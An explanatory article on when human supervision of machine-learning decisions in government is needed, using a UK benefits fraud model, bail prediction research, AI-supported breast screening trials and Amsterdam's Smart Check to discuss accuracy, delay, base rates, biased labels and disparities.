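# When human supervision of machine-learning decisions in government is necessary

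## What does it mean for a person to supervise a machine-learning decision?

Public bodies use computer programs to make, or help make, decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, whose tax return an inspector checks and which suspects the police release. Some of these programs apply rules written by people. Others use machine learning, in which software works out a rule for new cases from records of past ones. Human supervision, which regulators more often call human oversight, means that a person watches such a system, judges what it produces and can step in. People disagree about how much supervision a given decision needs, partly because they use the terms loosely.

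### One benefit claim, from data to letter

Ruth, a claimant invented for this example, has just applied for a state benefit and cannot wait five weeks for the first payment. She asks online for an advance of £400. Her request passes through a system much like the one described in *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the Department for Work and Pensions, the British benefits ministry.

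The data come from Ruth's form, which gives the date of the claim, her address, her bank and who lives with her. Some years earlier, the agency's analysts collected many thousands of past requests, each with a record of how it ended, and ran software to find the combination of details that best separated the fraudulent requests from the rest. The result is a machine-learning model, a program whose rule for turning inputs into outputs is fitted to past data rather than written by a person. The model turns Ruth's details into a risk score, an estimate of how likely her request is to be fraudulent. Her score is 0.83, and the agency flags any request that scores above its threshold of 0.80.

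A flagged request goes to an official, who opens the file, may phone Ruth, and then pays or refuses. A refusal, unlike a grant, is an adverse decision, and Ruth receives a letter with the reasons and a notice of her right to appeal. If the regulations let the official pay anyway in cases of "hardship", the official also has discretion, which is the legal freedom to choose between outcomes or to judge whether a case meets an open standard.

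Ruth is honest, so her flag is a false positive. Suppose that 10,000 people ask for an advance that month and 200 of the requests are fraudulent, a base rate of 2%. The model flags 300 requests, and 18 of them, or 6%, are fraudulent. That is three times the rate officials would find by pulling files at random, but the other 282 people flagged did nothing wrong. The remaining 182 fraudulent requests score below the threshold and go through as false negatives. Someone at the agency has to choose the threshold, and a lower one would catch more fraud but also stop more people like Ruth.

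The factor of three matches the real system. The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that the model was about three times better at finding fraud risk than a random control group in 2024–25, when the department paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. By comparison, officials rejected only about 7,000 requests that the model had flagged over three years, according to a letter from the department's top civil servant that appears in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

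Flagging a request can delay payment before any official makes a decision. When the system was new, the BBC's *Universal Credit* report noted that payments stayed on hold until an official had dealt with the referral. The Department for Work and Pensions puts the median extra wait at one day for requests that an official goes on to approve. Its assessment says there is "always a human intervention and decision", which is true of the flagged requests. But the assessment compares these with requests "approved automatically", on which officials seem to spend no time. So officials make the refusals, but many of the approvals appear to be solely automated decisions, meaning that no person is meaningfully involved before they take effect.

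### Hand-written rules and fitted models

Not all automated decisions involve machine learning. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making*, an Australian guide for agencies, describes a range from systems that calculate a payment using a formula in legislation to systems that make predictions, including machine learning. An auditor can read a hand-written rule line by line. If the rule is wrong, it is wrong in the same way for everyone who meets its conditions, so one careful check before launch can find the fault for all of them. A fitted model has no comparable line that explains Ruth's 0.83. Its output is a probability, so some of the people it flags will be innocent even when it works as intended, and it may never have received the fact that clears Ruth.

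Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false debts against benefit recipients, is the best-known scandal of automated welfare, but it didn't use a learned model. It ran on what the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, called "a system of business rules". Anton van den Hengel, who directs an Australian AI research centre, concluded in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt needed more AI, not less* (2023) that the failure was ordinary human decision-making "applied at scale". He is right about the technology, but the case is still relevant to supervision because a person can fail to check a rule's output just as easily as a model's.

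Many systems mix the two. British benefit claimants send their case managers about two million messages a month through an online journal, and PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions sorts them. The system searches for particular words and phrases, multiplies them by weights to predict how likely a message is to be urgent, and flags it as "urgent" if the result exceeds a chosen threshold. Retraining can introduce new weights and search terms. According to the department's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the flag helps staff decide which messages to answer first. A reason to set the threshold low is that a false negative may leave a message from someone in danger unread, while a false positive takes a caseworker only a few minutes.

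### Where the person stands

Several people could supervise the decision in Ruth's case. The official who must approve or change each flagged decision before it takes effect is a human in the loop. A manager who watches the daily count of flags, and can switch the model off if the count doubles overnight, is a human on the loop, who can step in but does not approve each decision. An appeals officer who reopens the refusal after Ruth complains carries out review after the fact.

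The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices the use of personal data by EU institutions, considers supervision of the running system the most consequential kind, because it is the last chance to stop a decision before it does harm. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also discusses sampling, where officials review a subset of finished decisions because there are too many to check. Sampling takes less work, but the harm may already have happened, and nobody reviews the cases outside the sample.

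"In the loop" is a vaguer phrase than it sounds, and Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, make it sharper with an idea from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop, hand a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. Write T for the program and f for the person's way of answering; together they compute a function, T^f. A question to the person counts as "real" only if more than one output is still possible after it, and the power to halt the machine does not count as an output. That yields three arrangements:

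- Trivial monitoring: the program asks no real questions. T^f is the same whatever f is, unless the person stops the machine. A clerk who can block Ruth's payment but not alter it is in this position.
- Endpoint action: the program asks exactly one real question, and the answer is the output. The official receives Ruth's file and chooses to pay, pay less or refuse.
- Involved interaction: the program asks more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance. The official corrects Ruth's address, has the system score her again, asks her for a document and runs it once more.

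Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person has more chances to notice a problem. They concede that more human steps also make the result harder to predict and explain. Greater safety is not assured, however, because their argument is theoretical and research they cite suggests that putting a human in the loop makes people more willing to use AI but may lower its accuracy.

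*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategic decision-maker, who chooses the model and the threshold, from the practical decision-maker, who handles cases. In its example, an employment service uses a program to predict a job seeker's chance of finding work from features such as age and care duties. The program recommends a treatment, such as a training course, and an official then decides. If officials may depart from the recommendation whenever they like, the strategic decision-maker has no control over what the service achieves. Even when officials may change only a small fraction of recommendations, Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that a strategic decision-maker who ignores these changes can pick the wrong algorithm. An override, a decision by the official that departs from the program's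 output, may therefore correct an error or replace the agency's policy with the official's own.

### When decision support works as automation

Agencies usually use the term "decision support" for an arrangement like Ruth's, in which the system's output goes to an official who makes the decision. Suppose the official sees the 0.83, refuses the request, and does the same with every other flagged request for a year. Every letter would have been the same without the official, so the threshold determined the outcomes even though a person formally decided each case.

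The EDPS treats a decision process as equivalent to an automated one when the official accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it, and notes that some writers call this "quasi-automation". The cause is usually called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than the evidence warrants, though a heavy caseload or a manager who dislikes overrides can have the same effect. One of the EDPS's examples is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say over custody or rehabilitation, but observers reported that the scores guided their decisions. Another example is VioGén, the Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, where an external audit found that police followed the recommendation in 95% of cases.

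A 95% agreement rate doesn't show whether reviewers override the tool when it is wrong. If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 95 times in 100, but so might a reviewer who occasionally overrides it at random. The EDPS accepts that high agreement may reflect justified trust. It still advises agencies to presume that a system is operating autonomously when officials rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design their safeguards accordingly.

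The British advances system has an unusual safeguard against officials copying the model's judgment. The Department for Work and Pensions does not show them the risk score or tell them that the model referred a case, and it mixes in requests from a control group. This also protects the measurement of the model's accuracy. The department counts a flag as correct when the official then refuses payment, so officials who deferred to a visible score would make the model look accurate whether it was or not. Officials may still guess that a case was sent to them for a reason. But they cannot judge a score they never see, so they decide each case without supervising the model. Analysts supervise the model by comparing the flagged group with the control group.

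In the EDPS paper, human oversight requires at least one operator who actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. An operator is someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. Oversight is "meaningful" when it is "active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions taken by the system", rather than a formality. It is "effective" when it has a "tangible, positive impact on outcomes", for instance by preventing harm or making decisions fairer.

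Both definitions depend on results, so assigning a person to oversee a system is not enough to satisfy either. They also make it true by definition that meaningful oversight improves decisions, but leave open how often oversight is meaningful in practice. The EDPS thinks that merely adding a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes. It offers these definitions as working terms, not as legal interpretation, and the legal tests of human involvement are separate.

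### Three senses of "necessary"

People who say a decision needs a human supervisor may be making any of three claims, and evidence against one does not necessarily weaken the other two.

Saying that human supervision is necessary may mean that the law requires it. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal bills, says in its guidance *Automated decision making* (2025) that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. If parliament hasn't given that authority, a person has to make the decision, however accurate the system is.

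Supervision may instead improve outcomes, for example by reducing wrongful refusals or fraud compared with the same system running alone. This is an empirical claim about a particular system and its reviewers, and it could be false.

The claim may instead be that the agency owes human supervision to the person affected. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter from an inquiry into AI, records several demands of this kind, none of which depends on how often the system makes mistakes. The Australian Council of Social Services wanted people to receive reasons, a fair chance to challenge the decision and information about where to find help. A civil liberties group wanted them to be able to "speak to a natural person". The Law Council of Australia submitted that some government decisions "should only be made by humans". Someone could accept the first demand and still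 doubt the last, since an agency might give reasons and offer an appeal to a human without having a human make the original decision.

Legal requirements, accuracy and what an agency owes an applicant are separate reasons for human review, and one can apply without the others. Suppose Ruth applies for an advance to pay her rent, and a statute lets the agency's system refuse applications on its own. A trial finds that the model alone wrongly refuses 2 in 100 honest applicants. When officials review all its decisions, the figure rises to 3, because they reject more honest applicants whom the model had approved than they save from wrongful refusal. Human review is then neither legally required nor good for accuracy. Ruth may still say that an agency that withholds her rent money owes her someone who will look at her case and answer for the result.

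If the model approved Ruth's £400 but no statute authorised a machine to do so, an official would legally have to sign the approval, even if signing never changed a payment and Ruth, having received her money, would not miss the signature. An official who checked a random sample of unflagged requests might find, among the 182 frauds below the threshold, a kind of fraud that the model had missed. This check could improve outcomes even though no statute requires it and no applicant has a right to it. Honest applicants in the sample would probably rather skip the check and be paid a day sooner.

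## What does machine learning do better than officials?

People who favour automating public decisions say that machines process more cases than officials can, treat like cases alike and predict more accurately. Where all of that is true, human review slows decisions and may make them worse. Green (2022), a critic of automation, concedes part of this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, writing that the evidence suggests algorithms make policy-relevant predictions "more accurately, fairly, and consistently than public servants". But both works he cites for this have the same first author, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg, so the claim depends heavily on whether Kleinberg's research is sound.

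### Consistency

An asylum seeker in the United States has to convince an immigration judge that they would face persecution at home because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) concluded that the outcome depends largely on which official decides the claim. They wrote that the most important moment in many cases is when a clerk randomly assigns the claim to an official.

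Reason's *Oh, to Be Chinese in Orlando* reports that judges granted asylum in 54% of cases in San Francisco and 12% in Atlanta between January 2000 and August 2004, against a national average of 40%. Part of that gap may reflect who applies where, since applicants from China succeed more often than applicants from Haiti. Differences between judges are harder to explain this way if a clerk assigns cases at random. *Asylum grant rates by judge's gender and previous work experience* (Pickens, 2019) charts grant rates of 54% for female judges and 37% for male judges. Among judges who had worked for a non-governmental organisation, the rates were 64% for women and 43% for men. A judge's sex has no bearing on whether an applicant is in danger, though some of the difference could come from which courts women sit in, since these are national figures.

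A fitted model would remove this lottery, because it gives the same file the same score in Atlanta as in San Francisco until someone retrains it. But if an agency fitted the model to past asylum decisions, the score would predict what judges do, because the records contain grants and refusals but not what later happened to the people refused. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Sagun, Şirin and Chen used machine learning to predict judges' decisions in this way. They presented their success as a concern about justice, since an outcome that is predictable early on may depend little on the hearing.

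Other remedies do not require machine learning. *Refugee Roulette* rejected enforced quotas and recommended better training and a more effective, independent appeals process. In a reply described in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky cautioned against drastic responses and argued that a country may have to live with some inconsistency.

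Some inconsistency between officials may be worth keeping. Green describes an old dilemma for front-line officials, who must treat everyone equally and also respond to each person's circumstances. A judge who gives weight to an unusual fact will look inconsistent in a table of grant rates. Attention to individual circumstances is a reasonable defence of a single surprising decision, but it is a weak explanation for a 17-point gap in grant rates between male and female judges.

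### Accuracy of prediction

Bail is a clearer test than asylum because the law makes the decision depend on a prediction, and the court can later see whether the prediction came true. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a model could have judged that risk better.

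In the study's 2017 working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues used records of 758,027 defendants arrested by New York City police between 2008 and 2013 whose release a judge had to decide. They set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, fitted the model to 443,751 others and tested it on the remaining 110,938. The model used each defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, including earlier failures to appear, but not race. It adds together many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions, to estimate the probability that the defendant will miss court. Each new tree gives the most weight to the cases that the earlier trees predicted worst.

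Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Their decisions differed most from the model's predictions for the riskiest defendants. Judges released almost half of the defendants the model ranked in the riskiest 1%. The model predicted that 62.6% of this group would fail to appear, and 56.3% of those released did.

A court can learn whether defendants would come back only if a judge releases them before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, where labels are the recorded outcomes used to train a model. It can make a model look better than it is. To adapt their example, suppose 100 young defendants look identical on paper, but 20 have gang tattoos that the judge can see and that are not recorded in the data. The judge jails those 20 and releases the other 80, of whom 8 miss court. The model therefore gives all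 100 a risk of 10%. If 12 of the tattooed defendants would also have missed court, releasing everyone would produce 20 failures, twice as many as the model predicts.

However, when the model would jail someone whom a judge released, the outcome is on record, so Kleinberg and colleagues first tested the model on extra jailings alone. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is working that day. Judges in the same courthouse therefore see similar defendants, but some release far more than others. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released and, on paper, jailed those with the highest risk scores until the release rate matched that of the next fifth.

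The stricter judges' extra jailings reduced failures to appear by 9.9%, while the model's would have reduced them by 20.1%. The model could have drawn all its extra jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the judges' came from that group. So the stricter judges often jailed lower-risk defendants and released riskier ones, which reluctance to jail people doesn't fully explain.

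This comparison would be misleading if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting dangers that aren't in the data, because the model would then have an easier pool to choose from. In that case, the people these judges released should have behaved better than people with similar records released by stricter judges. Kleinberg and colleagues looked for such a difference and found none.

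The study's best-known numbers come from a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranks all defendants and releases the least risky. Judges had jailed some of the people the model would release, so Kleinberg and colleagues estimated their outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The published article reports that if the model released the same share of defendants as the judges did, crime would fall by up to 24.7%, where "crime" in the New York data means failing to appear. If the crime rate were held constant instead, the jailing rate would fall by up to 41.9%. A similar exercise on 151,461 felony defendants in 40 large urban counties, where the outcome included re-arrest, gave smaller reductions of 18.8% in crime and 24.5% in jailing.

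Estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released brings back the tattoo problem, because judges may have acted on something the data doesn't record. The researchers therefore recalculated the New York gains under the assumption least favorable to the model, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court if released. The model still did better than the judges, but the reduction in failures to appear shrank to 58.3% of the original estimate and the reduction in jailing to 44.2%. This leaves roughly 14% fewer failures to appear or 19% fewer people in jail.

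In the simulation, the model could improve on judges' decisions without sacrificing two other aims that judges might have had and the model ignored, preventing violence and avoiding racial disparities. Re-arrests for violent crime also fell, by 15%, and a version that held the share of black and Hispanic defendants in jail at the judges' level kept almost all of the gain. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because it involves so few other aims. They warn that it would be "foolish" to conclude that a model could improve sentencing just because it predicts reoffending well, since a sentence also depends on deterrence, retribution and remorse. The same caution applies to any public decision in which an official must weigh more than a prediction.

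To investigate why the judges did worse, the researchers built a second model that predicted judges' decisions without using data on who failed to appear. Jailing people in the order this model suggested would have reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the real judges, for the same 6.6-point increase in jailing. The judges had also seen the defendants' demeanour and clothes, which were not in the model's data, but on average the additional information from the courtroom seems to have misled them. This weakens the usual argument for having an official look at a case, which is that the official can see what the data leave out.

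All these gains are simulated, and no judge in the study used the model. The calculations assume that judges would follow every recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues accept that only pilots could reveal the real effect, which might be smaller or larger. Much would depend on whether judges' overrides add useful information or bring back human mistakes, which Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) study in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*.

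Some of the gain does not require machine learning. Logistic regression, a much older statistical method, also beat the judges, although the machine-learning model's gain was 25% larger. Some judges may also not be at fault. Ashesh Rambachan, an economist who also studied New York's pretrial decisions, estimates that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, according to Courthouse News. That figure is a minimum, so the other judges may make them too.

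### Speed and volume

The most obvious advantage of machine learning is speed. British benefit claimants send two million messages every month. Reading them at one minute each would take about 33,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. Software can sort them as they arrive. Hand-written rules are fast too, but machine learning works just as quickly on tasks where nobody can write down the rules, such as finding a small tumour on an X-ray.

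Sweden's public breast screening programme has tested how much work this saves. Normally, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays and recall her for further tests if they suspect cancer. In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the examinations that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious spots on the higher-scoring images, and radiologists were told to look at the marks only after reading the image themselves.

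The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Radiologists with AI support still found more cancers (338 against 262) and gave almost the same number of women a false alarm (772 against 765). The 44.2% reduction is in readings, not hours, and the total cost also depends on the price of the software.

Every examination in the AI group still went to at least one radiologist, and radiologists made every decision to recall. The software labelled 655 examinations as extra high risk, its strongest warning, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false positive. They recalled 38.9% of them and dismissed about 400 warnings. Hernström and colleagues take this as evidence that giving radiologists the final say helps keep false alarms down. MASAI therefore shows that software can nearly halve the human work on a task while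 a person still looks at every case, but it did not test what would happen without that person.

Screening that finds more cancers could still miss dangerous ones, so the trial also measured interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The researchers had set out to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI, and they did. Screening with AI also caught 80.5% of all cancers, compared with 73.8% in the control group, and cleared the same share of healthy women.

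Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" with AI, 82 against 93, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The trial was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of X-ray machine and fairly experienced radiologists, as Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* points out. Results from elsewhere are similar, however. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, Denmark's programme detected more cancers with AI while cutting reading work by 33.5%, and a German study of 463,094 women also found higher detection with AI.

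### Delay as a harm

Breast radiologists are in short supply, so a second reading takes time they could spend on other patients. NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* describes a British trial, planned to include nearly 700,000 women, testing whether most images need only one specialist instead of two. The health service hopes the time saved will help to reduce waiting lists. This is still a hope, and Jessie Gommers, the lead author of MASAI's final results, said only that freeing radiologists for other work "might shorten the waiting times for patients" in a statement carried by AJMC (2026).

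The same arithmetic applies to benefit claims. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 claims a week and requires an official to review each one, but its officials can finish only 950. The backlog grows by 50 a week. After a year, 2,600 people are waiting, and a new claimant waits almost three weeks before anyone opens the file. Ruth, who needed £400 for her rent, could lose her home in that time even if no official made a mistake.

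People in the queue are also easy to overlook. While Ruth waits, she has no decision to appeal, and the agency's error rate leaves her out because it covers only finished cases. A minister who introduces compulsory review can point to the people whom reviewers saved from a wrongful refusal, but nobody records who fell into debt while waiting for a reviewer.

The agency could reduce this delay by hiring more officials to review cases or, as in the British advances system, by sending only some cases to a person. Delay does the most harm to people who need something from the state, such as a payment, a diagnosis or release from jail. A claimant whom the agency wants to penalise may welcome it, because she keeps her money until somebody decides.

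## Where does pattern detection go wrong in public decisions?

A model can predict better than officials on average and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Its mistakes have several causes, and an official who reads one file at a time can catch only some of the mistakes.

### Rare events and false alarms

Only 6% of the flags in Ruth's example were correct, and even a much better model flags many honest people when fraud is rare. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2%, or 2,000, are fraudulent. Its model flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and only 5% of the honest ones. It catches 1,800 fraudulent claims and misses 200. But it also flags 4,900 of the 98,000 honest claims, so only 27% of its 6,700 flags are correct.

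If b is the base rate, d the share of fraudulent claims the model flags and f the share of honest claims it flags, then:

share of flags that are correct = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

With the same detection rate d and false-positive rate f, 82% of the model's flags would be correct if one claim in five were fraudulent, and 8% if one in 200 were. An agency therefore can't judge a model by its detection rate alone. Overall accuracy is no better a guide. The model in the example classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, while a program that never flagged anyone would classify about 98% correctly.

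With a higher threshold, the model might flag 1% of honest claims and 60% of fraudulent ones. Then 55% of its flags would be correct, but it would miss 800 frauds instead of 200.

Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how a council of benefit recipients and advocates used the base rate to argue against Smart Check, Amsterdam's fraud model. The council wrote that only about 3% of welfare applications are fraudulent, so screening everyone was "disproportionate". But a low base rate doesn't by itself make screening disproportionate, because a flag that is right 27% of the time is still more than 13 times better than picking files at random. Such a flag may be worth using if it leads to a five-minute check, but if it stops payment, 4,900 honest people go without money.

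### Labels that record past enforcement

In the example, somebody knows which claims were fraudulent. In practice, agencies usually know only what their investigators suspected or found, so they train models on a proxy label, a recorded fact that stands in for the real outcome.

Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claimants, and 30 in each commit fraud. Investigators check 400 claimants at random in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 12 cases of fraud in the first and 3 in the second. If the agency's analysts treat every unchecked claimant as honest, their model will rate fraud as four times as common in the first district. In *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, O'Sullivan (2026) argues that welfare fraud models make this mistake on a large scale, because agencies have watched poor people and minorities more closely than others.

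Fitting the model only to people who were investigated would remove the error in this example because the investigators chose at random, but real investigators choose people they suspect. Amsterdam fitted Smart Check to 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation worthy". Staff who screened the city's claimants by hand flagged only about 7%, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation. The model therefore estimated investigators' judgments of people they already had reason to investigate, a problem related to the selective labels in the bail data.

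The British advances model has a similar origin. According to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, the Department for Work and Pensions trained it on past claimant data and fraud referrals. A referral shows only that someone suspected fraud.

When Amsterdam tested its own caseworkers, it found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the first version of Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag men and foreigners. These results don't fit neatly with the explanation people often give, that such a model copies the prejudices of the officials who made the records. The model may still have learned an older bias, since the two tests covered different cases from the training records. Even so, nobody could have predicted its bias by studying caseworkers' current decisions.

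### Changed conditions

A fitted model relies on new cases resembling the old ones. Amsterdam's Smart Check is a useful test of this assumption because the city built it with unusual care and gave journalists several versions of the model and results for real applicants.

The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the final decision.

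Before deploying the model, the city ran it on about 11 months of recent applications, and staff reinvestigated the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as Westerners. The data scientists responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, they gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less, and they did the opposite among the other cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

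In 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. This time women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners to be. Investigations went up instead of down, and the chance that an investigation would find something barely changed. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €535,000.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low, because cases that deserved investigation were far more common in the training data than among real applicants. As a rough illustration, suppose half the people in the training data deserved investigation, 7% of real applicants do, and the two populations are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means the odds that a person deserves investigation are 1.27 to 1. Among real applicants, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of 1 to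 1, so the same score means a chance of only about 9%. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold.

The reversal in bias is harder to explain. Reweighting evened out the model's treatment of one set of past applicants, but the next set may have differed in ways no one measured. Chance may also have contributed, since a few months of applications is a small sample.

### Facts missing from the record

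Even with good labels and stable conditions, a model can use only what somebody has recorded. The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and others published in 2020, tested how well such records predict later outcomes. It drew on a study of thousands of American families who had a child around 2000. The organisers gave researchers 12,942 pieces of information about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. The researchers used this information to predict six outcomes at age 15, including eviction, job loss and the child's school grades. They had the actual grades of 2,121 children for building their models, and the organisers scored the predictions on other children.

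About 160 teams took part. The best prediction of grades scored 0.19 on a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. Results for the other five outcomes were also poor, but *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* cautions that such scores are hard to compare across outcomes. For example, the outcomes were not equally common in the training data, where 21% of families had a layoff but only 6% had an eviction.

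Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error of any such prediction into two parts. Let Y be the outcome, X the recorded facts and f(X) the prediction:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

The first term on the right, irreducible error, measures how much outcomes vary among people whose records are identical. The second, learning error, measures how far the prediction is from the true average for those people. Better software or more training cases can reduce only the second. Somebody has to record different facts about people to reduce the first.

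The researchers interviewed 40 of the families to find out which facts were missing. A boy they call Charles had grades of 1.75, while the best model predicted 3.15. He attended school online, and that term he had moved to the basement, where he played video games until his mother put a stop to it. Nobody could have recorded this when he was nine. Lola had grades of 3.75, above the predicted 3.04. When she was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school each morning. The survey didn't ask about the neighbour, although it could have.

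Predicting life outcomes can remain difficult even with data on far more than 2,121 people. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 147 researchers were asked to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some of them used government registers covering the whole population, with about four million people to train on. Their best model found 64% of those who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one. A language model adapted to the task did slightly worse than ordinary decision trees. Beyond about 100,000 training cases, extra data hardly helped, and the five best models all missed the same 21% of people who became parents.

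Other researchers in the competition used a survey that asked whether and when people intended to have a child, which the registers don't record. A simple model based on that answer alone did better than most of the survey models submitted. The best survey model also made smaller errors than the best register model when both predicted for the same people, even though the registers held millions of records.

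Some later results are less discouraging. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that predictions from essays were nearly as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from genetic data or expert assessment, although it covered only people born in Britain in 1958. Written text may contain some information that registers leave out.

Officials would not necessarily predict better than a model. Human forecasts also contain both irreducible and learning error, and the New York judges did worse than a model even though they could see the defendants. But officials can sometimes obtain a missing fact. Fraud depends on present facts, so an official who doubts Ruth's address can phone her and ask for a tenancy agreement. Nobody can look up whether a prisoner will reoffend. As Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unequal Uncertainty*, a person deciding such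 cases without the model's help "has no better access to the future outcome than the model".

### The same error in thousands of cases

A consistent model also repeats its mistakes across many cases. If an official wrongly refuses Ruth's advance, she may apply again and find a more sympathetic official, but a faulty model will flag the same details every time. The Pulitzer Center mentions that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and that Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents in the childcare benefits affair.

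The British advances model scores almost a million requests a year, according to *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a report by the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* disclosed that an early internal analysis had found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The Department for Work and Pensions published a fuller analysis in July 2025, covering the year to March. It compares how often the model flagged each group with how often officials then refused the flagged requests. The department counts a refusal as a correct flag. A figure of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

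| Group | Compared with | Rate of flags | Rate of correct flags among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department considers a higher flag rate reasonable if more of those flags are also correct, as they are for the youngest claimants. The opposite happened for claimants aged 55 to 65, and the department admits that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

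The model flagged non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and its flags were correct about as often for both groups. Non-UK applicants were therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly flagged, even though the similar accuracy of the flags can make the model look fair. By the same reasoning, claimants aged 55 to 65 were wrongly flagged at least 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44.

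Nationality apparently isn't in the data, so removing it would not help. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA, 2026), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, examined classified information about the model and accepted that nationality is not one of its risk factors. Other details must therefore be acting as proxies for nationality, as they probably did in Smart Check. The department found "minimal concerns" of unfair treatment, on the grounds that a human makes the decision and the delay is short, but promised to retrain the model.

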